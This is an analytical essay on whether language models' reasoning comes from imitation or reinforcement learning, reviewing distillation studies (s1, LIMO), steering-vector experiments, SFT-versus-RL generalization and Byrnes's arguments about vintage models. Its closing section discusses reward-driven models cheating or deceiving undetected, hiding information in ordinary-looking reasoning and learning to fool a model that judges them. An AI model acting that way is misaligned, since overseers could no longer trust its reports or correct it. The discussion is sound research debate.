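| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) |
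|---|---|---|
| None, as measured for *s1* | – | 26.7 |
| Gemini traces, chosen at random | 1,000 | 36.7 |
| Gemini traces, chosen for *s1* | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| All the Gemini traces | 59,000 | 53.3 |
| None, as measured for *LIMO* | – | 16.5 |
| NuminaMath, ordinary worked solutions | 100,000 | 6.5 |
| OpenThoughts, traces from R1 | 114,000 | 50.2 |
| *LIMO* | 817 | 57.1 |

The starting model has two scores because Muennighoff and colleagues scored its most probable answer, while Ye and colleagues averaged the scores of 16 sampled answers. The improvement from 26.7% to 50.0% is seven more correct answers on the 30 problems. The *s1* model reached 56.7%, or two more correct answers, when a program added "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning.

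Both groups conclude that the ability was already in the model. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model acquired it in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". A grader judged only 53.6% of their chosen traces correct, which gives this view some support. The student can hardly have been learning right answers from those traces, and was more likely learning a way of working through problems, as Llama did from examples of backtracking that ended in wrong solutions.

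Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by training Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer Qwen2.5 model. Pretraining clearly matters, but the comparison doesn't establish that Qwen2.5 could already reason at length before it was trained on the examples. Its pretraining data included better mathematics and code, so its higher score may come from having learned more mathematics.

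A model's success after training on a few examples doesn't prove that it already had the ability either. In *Primitives and Paths*, Gemma learned to combine two operations from 300 worked examples, although it had failed every test problem before training. Sampling Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct many times on the problems that only its fine-tuned versions solved would test more directly whether it already had the ability to solve them.

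The choice of teacher also seems to matter more than we would expect if the traces only activated existing abilities. Among the other 32B models listed in *s1*, one trained on 17,000 examples from QwQ scored 43.3% on AIME, and one trained on 17,000 from the stronger R1 scored 63.3%. Better traces may only activate existing abilities more effectively, but they may also add new ones.

### Copying answers and copying reasoning

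Earlier attempts to copy stronger models were much less successful. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not the knowledge behind it. Increasing the data to 150 million tokens hardly helped.

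A chatbot's answer usually gives a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. If the student lacks the necessary knowledge, it can lower its loss by imitating the style of such answers, and it may learn to state things without the knowledge to support them. A reasoning trace includes the intermediate steps, which makes each one easier to learn, as the running answers did in the parity experiments. The student also learns to write at length when solving new problems, which lets it use more computation on each one.

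The NuminaMath result in the table suggests that written steps alone aren't enough. Those 100,000 solutions also show their working, yet training on them lowered the model's AIME score by ten points. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning quality more directly by training models on five versions of the solutions to the same 500 problems. Models trained on the best solutions, which explained their steps and checked them thoroughly, scored about 15 points higher on AIME than models trained on the worst, which only listed the steps.

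The student models had also improved between 2023 and 2025. Ye and colleagues' result with Qwen1.5 suggests that good traces would have helped the models Gudibande and colleagues used much less. Better traces and better student models probably both contributed, but nobody has separated their effects by training a 2023 model and a 2025 model on both kinds of data.

### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) argue that distillation adds new ways of reasoning, contrary to the view that it only draws out what a model already knows. They argue that this view describes reinforcement learning instead. They compared nine pairs, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning by the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, four were distilled from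 R1, and the ninth, QwQ-32B, was trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning.

Their method has three steps:

1. Find the reasoning behaviours. The researchers averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its traces. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each sentence with a few features from a short list. This gave 5 to 15 categories per model, and a language model read typical sentences from each category and named it. The categories are meant to capture behaviours such as checking a result or backtracking.
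2. Find a way to trigger each behaviour in the base model. The researchers ran the base model on the reasoning model's text and found the places where the two predicted different tokens. For each category, they trained a vector, a list of numbers to add to the base model's activations, that made the reasoning model's token more likely.
3. Let the reasoning model decide when. The base model writes the answer. Where the two models disagree about the next token, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a category, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

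The score for this hybrid is the share of the reasoning model's gain that it recovers:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On MATH500, for example, the 32B base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the model trained with reinforcement learning 95.8%. The hybrid recovered 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the other two, or about 60%. The next table gives the average recovery over MATH500, GSM8K and another set of mathematics problems.

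| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation from R1 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation from R1 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation from R1 | 19 |
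| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from R1 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning (QwQ) | 20 |

Venhoff and colleagues report average recoveries of about 76% for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. But the four distilled models average about 8.5%, and only including QwQ among them brings the average to 11%.

The vectors seem to work by triggering particular behaviours at suitable moments. In two of the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, recovery fell from about 77% to 20–28% when the program chose categories at random. With random vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model. In the pairs trained with reinforcement learning, the program steered only about 5–12% of the tokens, and it added a general push towards a behaviour instead of supplying the token itself. This experiment is therefore better evidence of what the base model can do than the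 one that borrowed one token in 25 from a trained model.

### New moves or just a different teacher?

All the reinforcement learning pairs use general Qwen2.5 models, while the two distilled pairs with no recovery use a mathematics model and a Llama model. The difference in base models can't explain the whole gap in recovery, because at 32B both groups start from Qwen2.5-32B and the recovery is still 68% against 20%.

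The smallest distilled model scored 93.4% on MATH500 in this study, but DeepSeek reported 83.9% for the same model. If the grading was too generous, the gaps are uncertain. However, using DeepSeek's score would raise that model's recovery on MATH500 only from about 6% to 9%, so the contrast would remain.

A more serious problem is that the models differ in both how they were trained and where their reasoning came from. A model trained with reinforcement learning builds on its own attempts, so its traces stay fairly close to what its base model would write. The distilled students copied R1, a much larger model with its own style of reasoning. Low recovery might therefore reflect how unfamiliar R1's reasoning was to the students rather than imitation itself. To test this, researchers could distil the 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero model into a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B and repeat the analysis. If recovery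 stayed near 68%, the choice of teacher would be the better explanation.

Low recovery may also just mean that the method failed to find suitable vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. A base model could have the necessary behaviours in a form that 15 vectors can't trigger. The results for reinforcement learning are easier to interpret, since a hybrid that succeeds must be using abilities the base model has. These results fit the evidence from pass@k and opening cues, although some of the recovered gain may again come from better formatting.

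So the first half of this interpretation is well supported for these models, and the second half is plausible but unproven. Learning when is not trivial, since inserting "Wait" at the wrong moments made a base model much worse.

The claims about *s1* and *LIMO* could also fit this reading. A thousand traces may mostly bring out behaviours a strong model already has, while 800,000 may change the behaviours themselves. Applying Venhoff and colleagues' method to the *s1* and *LIMO* models would test this.

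### When the rules change after training

If students only copy the surface of their training examples, they should fail when the task changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a card game in which the player combines four cards by arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt explained the rule each time. In a second task, which involved following directions through a city, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

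All the models started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. Some then had more supervised fine-tuning and others had reinforcement learning, using the same amount of compute. The table shows the percentage of games won or navigation steps correct under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
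| Cards, in images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning greatly hurt performance here, especially in navigation. Reinforcement learning produced modest gains in the card game, and these depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback from a checker. Accuracy under the new rule rose by about six points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round.

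Reinforcement learning also depended on imitation. When Chu and colleagues applied it to the card game without fine-tuning the model first, every run failed because the model's rambling answers earned no useful reward. Starting from a model with too much fine-tuning also failed, because reinforcement learning couldn't stop it from applying the old rule.

The title is too general for these results. Every training example used the same card values, so a model could fit the examples equally well by reading the rule or by always treating a king as 10. Varying the card values in the training data might help, as varying the names did in Blocksworld. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause in the training data, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to close the generalization gap in models that handle both images and text.

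*LIMO* is a counterexample to the idea that fine-tuning only memorises. Its training problems contained no Chinese, but the model's score on problems from a Chinese mathematics competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. Its score on GPQA's science questions also rose, from 48.0% to 66.7%. These tests are easier in one respect, since nothing in them contradicts what the model learned in training. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a way of working that carries over to new subjects, but it can also ingrain a habit so firmly that the model ignores its instructions.

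### Does distillation count as imitation?

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes considers a company that fine-tunes its model on traces from another company's RLVR model. He thinks this should count as reinforcement learning, even though it has the structure of imitation, but he allows that the right classification depends on the question. One of his questions is whether a model will pursue a goal ruthlessly, which he expects much more from reinforcement learning than from imitating people. A student model could plausibly pick up that tendency from its teacher's traces, so for this question it makes sense to consider where the traces came from.

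The student learns to solve new problems without receiving any reward of its own. This is the most useful result for the question of whether prediction can teach reasoning, and his classification obscures it. If selection anywhere in the history of the data made imitation count as reinforcement learning, training on published proofs would count too, because mathematicians checked them.

In distillation, a small model imitates reasoning that was already selected by reward in the larger one. Distillation therefore shows that next-token training can pass on long, self-correcting reasoning, but not that such reasoning could have arisen without reward. Byrnes wrote in reply to a reader that distillation takes far less computing than reinforcement learning but can't advance the state of the art.

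Newer methods make the boundary between imitation and reinforcement learning less clear. According to the newsletter Interconnects, a common recipe in 2026 is to train several specialist models, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and merge them into one by on-policy distillation. The student model generates its own text and learns to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. As in reinforcement learning, it trains on its own attempts, but the training signal measures agreement with the teacher rather than success. The merged model could be better overall than any single specialist without outperforming any of them in that specialist's own field.

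No one has tested whether people could replace the larger model as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that students trained on a strong model's outputs consistently did better than those trained on human data, but human solutions usually leave out the false starts and checks that make reasoning traces useful. A fairer test would take a base model that predates reasoning models and train it on people's full recorded reasoning for a thousand hard problems, including their failed attempts.

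## How much imitation can supply, and whether it can create new concepts

Distillation needs a first model to copy, and that model learned from human text before it learned from reward. Byrnes thinks most of what today's language models can do still comes from that text. He agrees that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards matters a great deal in practice. But he estimates that even if it takes half of a model's training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model gains in training, since each attempt earns only one score.

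That figure doesn't measure how much RLVR changes the model, because one bit of reward can still move the weights a lot. Byrnes also uses a measure that depends only on how often the model succeeds before and after each stage of training.

### Bits of selection

The measure counts how many times the success rate doubles:

bits of selection = log₂(success rate after / success rate before)

Suppose a base model solves a problem 0.1% of the time and reinforcement learning raises this to 90%. That is a 900-fold increase, or about 10 bits. But imitation first had to bring the model to 0.1%. In Byrnes's made-up example, the chance of success starts at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so reaching 0.1% took 322 bits.

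A model that picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about a 1 in 10⁹⁹ chance of writing a particular 22-token answer. Usually many different texts would count as correct, which improves the odds, but most solutions are much longer than 22 tokens.

Reinforcement learning deserves more credit on problems that the base model almost never solves. In Byrnes's 20-step example, if reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step from 10% to 95%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 1 in 10²⁰ to 36%, a gain of 65 bits. Byrnes replies that long problems are also far harder for a random model. If each step took ten tokens and only one wording counted as correct, a random model would be about 2,990 bits short of certain success, and imitation would supply about 2,930 of them.

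Most of those bits pay for spelling, grammar and well-formed equations, however. Someone interested in reasoning could reasonably start from a model that already writes fluent mathematics but picks each step at random from ten plausible ones:

| Starting point for the 20-step problem | Bits from imitation | Bits from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | About 2,930 | 65 |
| Fluent mathematics, random steps | 0 | 65 |

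The measure therefore supports Byrnes's claim about language models' abilities as a whole. We can't use it to determine how much of their reasoning comes from imitation, because the answer depends on the starting point we choose.

### Why spend so much on a few bits?

The reader who objected that some bits matter more than others noted that he could write a complete reinforcement learning program in about 500 lines of Python, so a general method of learning takes little information to specify. Pretraining, by contrast, stores many facts such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. Byrnes agreed that the pastry is irrelevant but pointed out that pretraining teaches more than facts. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, a prediction like that can become an action.

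The parity experiments show that a few bits can make a large difference. To go from writing out the steps in 10% of answers to doing so every time, the model needed only 3.3 bits, though it had already learned the steps themselves from text.

Another reader asked why laboratories would spend 20% or more of their compute on reinforcement learning if it contributes little (the 20% is itself a guess). A company should divide its compute so that an extra dollar improves the model equally whether it goes to pretraining or reinforcement learning. Its spending then reflects the value of a little more reinforcement learning, not how much each stage has contributed in total. Pretraining also has steeply diminishing returns. One reader estimated that ten times the compute removes only about 11% of the loss that training could still remove. At that point, spending more on reinforcement learning can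 improve the model more, even if pretraining supplied nearly everything the model knows. Distillation would cost even less, but the developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to distill from.

### What readable reasoning suggests

Byrnes also sees evidence of imitation's influence in the fact that people can still read most chains of thought. A model that imitates human text will write readable text. RLVR usually scores only the answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. If reward had reshaped the model thoroughly, he would expect the reasoning to drift towards a shorthand that people couldn't read. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese may be a mild case of such drift.

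One reader objected that new ways of thinking needn't look strange in writing. Mathematicians and chess players often report insights they can't put into words, yet write their notes in ordinary language. Byrnes replied that he was only ruling out a complete transformation. If a teenager in her first number theory course could see the notes she would write as a research mathematician, she would understand almost nothing. Language models' reasoning, he argued, hasn't moved that far from the text they learned from. This is a fair argument that the change hasn't been large, but it doesn't rule out a small change that matters a lot.

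### A model that has never seen linear algebra

People developed language, mathematics and science without a more advanced civilisation to copy, and each generation built on concepts earlier ones had invented. Byrnes calls this open-ended growth in knowledge continual learning, and argues that a model can't learn to do it by imitating others who do.

Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a deep Q-network, an agent that learns Atari games by Q-learning, as the agent improves from random play over a million moves. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights. It may well play as the agent did at any stage in the training data. But Byrnes doesn't expect it to go on improving for another ten million moves and find strategies that weren't in that data, because it would have to reproduce millions of changes to the agent's weights using only its own activations.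 An ideal predictor that could search every possible program would find Q-learning and run it, but a transformer is limited to the closest imitation that fits into a forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces a token.

Some of Byrnes's readers cited experiments on "algorithm distillation", in which transformers learn from recordings of other agents' training. Byrnes suspects that these models have learned good moves from the recordings rather than how to learn. He suggests ending the recordings before the agents have finished improving, then checking whether the transformer performs better than anything in the recordings. He knows of no convincing demonstration of this.

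In a different thought experiment, about language models, developers remove everything related to linear algebra from a model's training data, train the model, and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because of its limited serial depth (the number of steps that can build on one another within a forward pass).

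To understand eigenvectors, for example, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. In a transformer, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so a chain of unfamiliar concepts uses up layers one after another. The next token starts again at the bottom layer with the same weights, whereas a student who reaches the chapter on eigenvectors has already changed her brain by studying the earlier chapters.

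One reader replied that writing removes this limit. Once the model has worked out what a matrix does, it can write down the conclusion, which is then available from the first layer of the next forward pass. Later tokens can also use the cached activations of earlier ones. A cache full of good explanations might therefore replace updated weights, and reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its early layers.

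Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook pages. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to this model within one forward pass, neither could its notes. Another reader pointed out that the cache helps less than it might seem to, because early layers can look up only the results of other early layers. The results of later layers reach them only through the words the model writes.

Whether Byrnes is right depends on whether a model has to grasp a concept all at once in order to use it. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the vector (1, 1):

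2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3

1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

The result, (3, 3), is three times the original, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. A model could check this by looking up the definition, then multiplying and comparing, without representing the whole concept in a single pass. Malach's theorem also shows that written steps can carry out any efficient computation.

Byrnes accepts that a model could follow such rules, but he doesn't count this as understanding. His experiment requires insights such as seeing that eigenvectors might help with a problem that never mentions them, which a model can't get from a definition. The serial-depth argument is least certain for such insights, because nobody knows how much of a mathematician's insight could be written out as small steps.

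### Models that have never heard of a computer

Nobody seems to have run the linear algebra experiment, but several groups have trained "vintage" models on text from before a cut-off date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) describe the largest they know of, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Mathematicians already knew much of linear algebra by then, so talkie can't be used to test Byrnes's example exactly. But it can be tested on programming, because digital computers didn't exist yet.

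The researchers put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave models 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval. In one problem, the prompt included a function that encodes text by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus. This solution is correct and suggests that the model has some idea of an inverse function.

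All of the vintage models' correct programs were either one simple line or a small change to an example. Models with the same architecture trained on web data, which includes code, did far better. The vintage models' scores rose slowly with training compute.

This is roughly what Byrnes would predict, but it's weak evidence for his claim. The prompt contained a few examples rather than a textbook, and talkie is a small model by current standards. Its training text is also full of scanning errors. In a controlled comparison, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A better vintage model might get further with the same prompt. Levine and colleagues estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable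 as the original ChatGPT.

Fine-tuning talkie has produced more impressive programming than prompting it. Hugging Face's *talkie 1930 coder* describes a version fine-tuned on 100,000 recorded attempts at software tasks. It solves 4.48% of a set of real software problems, according to Featherless' *talkie 1930 coder*. That rate is low, but these problems usually involve finding and fixing faults in large existing programs. So imitation can teach a model concepts that were missing from its earlier training. The comparison with prompting isn't fair, though, because the fine-tuned model saw far more examples. It also learned from those who already knew how to program, whereas Byrnes's argument is about concepts that nobody has yet.

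A harder test is whether a vintage model could make a discovery that came after its cut-off. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how Michael Hla tried something similar with quantum mechanics, using a model of 3.3 billion parameters that he built from pre-1900 text. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained an even smaller model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Explaining a new thing through familiar ones is a natural first step towards a concept, but this analogy doesn't help anyone predict what a computer does.

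Any claimed discovery would also have to be checked for modern text that leaked into the training data. The 13-billion-parameter model talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations because modern material slipped through the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how unlikely a model rates each event and whether it can recall it. The test can't catch every leak, because even a correct answer about an early event may come from a modern account of it.

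### Can a predictor surpass its authors?

Yudkowsky argues for a higher limit because models are trained to predict text, which can be much harder than writing it, as in his example of the prime numbers. Scientists learn the results of an experiment by running it, but a model that predicts those results from the paper's description of the method has to know something about the world that the scientists may not have known beforehand. Similarly, a writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict as it goes along. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* concludes that nothing in the task limits a predictor to human ability.

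Some reviewers of the essay accept this conclusion but not all of the essay's inferences from it. An objective can reward an ability that the model never acquires, so we can infer little about what a transformer will learn from what a perfect predictor would need. For example, the loss rewarded the path-star models for looking ahead on every problem, but they kept guessing. A model that did surpass the writers it learned from might also not show it in normal use. If it continues a weak student's proof, the best prediction is more weak work, and getting anything better would require a suitable prompt or some form of selection.

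Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because new theorems and scientific discoveries aren't in the human data. They want models to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more while a proof checker tested its work. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

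Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of what a model proposes to do. An expert who judges a cake by its recipe may reject a strange recipe that would have made a good cake, and the model then never learns that the recipe works. Someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call rewards based on actual outcomes "grounded", and suggest others such as exam results for a tutor or heart rate for a health assistant.

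Their historical argument applies more directly to imitation. A model trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world. They argue that a model that can't run such tests becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

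Yudkowsky's example of the scientific paper partly answers this. Human text records the results of a vast number of experiments, so a model that predicts this text learns from consequences secondhand and might find unnoticed patterns in them. But the model can't choose the next experiment. The models trained on a fixed graph had the same difficulty with unrecorded connections.

The evidence that reward can fill this gap comes mainly from fields with an exact checker. AlphaZero needed only the rules of its games, and AlphaProof had software that could verify every proof. Reward signals such as heart rates and exam results are slower, noisier and easier to manipulate. Byrnes says it is still an open question whether having a program check their answers would be enough for language models to master a subject far from anything people have thought about. He notes that mathematicians could follow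 at least one recent proof by a language model using concepts they already had. By contrast, people took about 200 years to build the concepts of modern number theory. His judgement rests on very few results and may soon be out of date.

### Staying close to people, or pursuing a score

Byrnes cares where a model's abilities come from largely because he expects the source to affect how the model behaves. Imitation keeps a model's behaviour roughly within the human range, which includes plenty of bad behaviour. Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, Sydney, alarmed many users. Byrnes understands that it was trained without reinforcement learning, and he describes its misbehaviour as recognisably human. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, including cheating and deception that go undetected, so he expects models that get their abilities mainly from it to pursue their goals ruthlessly.

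*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* makes a similar case. A model that learns only to predict human text is under little pressure to surpass people or to deceive them strategically. Rewarding a model for its final results encourages it to plan, and may lead it to hide useful information in reasoning that looks ordinary. The essay goes too far in treating predictors as untrained to plan ahead, since base models can plan a rhyme. Human text also contains lying and scheming, and one of Byrnes's readers worried that reward could combine and exaggerate such material into something quite unlike a normal person.

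The argument about continual learning makes this worry more serious. Suppose developers sealed a large group of models in a simulated world for a century, hoping they would develop new sciences. The models would need a reliable way to choose which ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. Byrnes thinks that only success at some goal could provide one. As the models learned more from that success, the influence of the human text would fade. If he is right, developers can get open-ended discovery only through training that weakens the influence that keeps the models' behaviour human.

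Another reader was more optimistic and suggested repeating character training as the models learned, so that they would keep good principles. Byrnes replied that character training works because, in human text, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest behaviour. The further a model moves from that text, the less reason there is to expect the connection to hold. Developers could instead have a fixed model judge the others' behaviour, but the others might learn to fool it. Silver and Sutton are more hopeful about reward itself, and suggest that users' feedback could correct a mistaken goal by adjusting which signals count as success.

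Yudkowsky doubts that imitation makes a model human-like. He compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his mistakes. She can play him, mistakes included, without becoming as error-prone as he is. If language models work this way, their human-sounding text is weak evidence of how they think.
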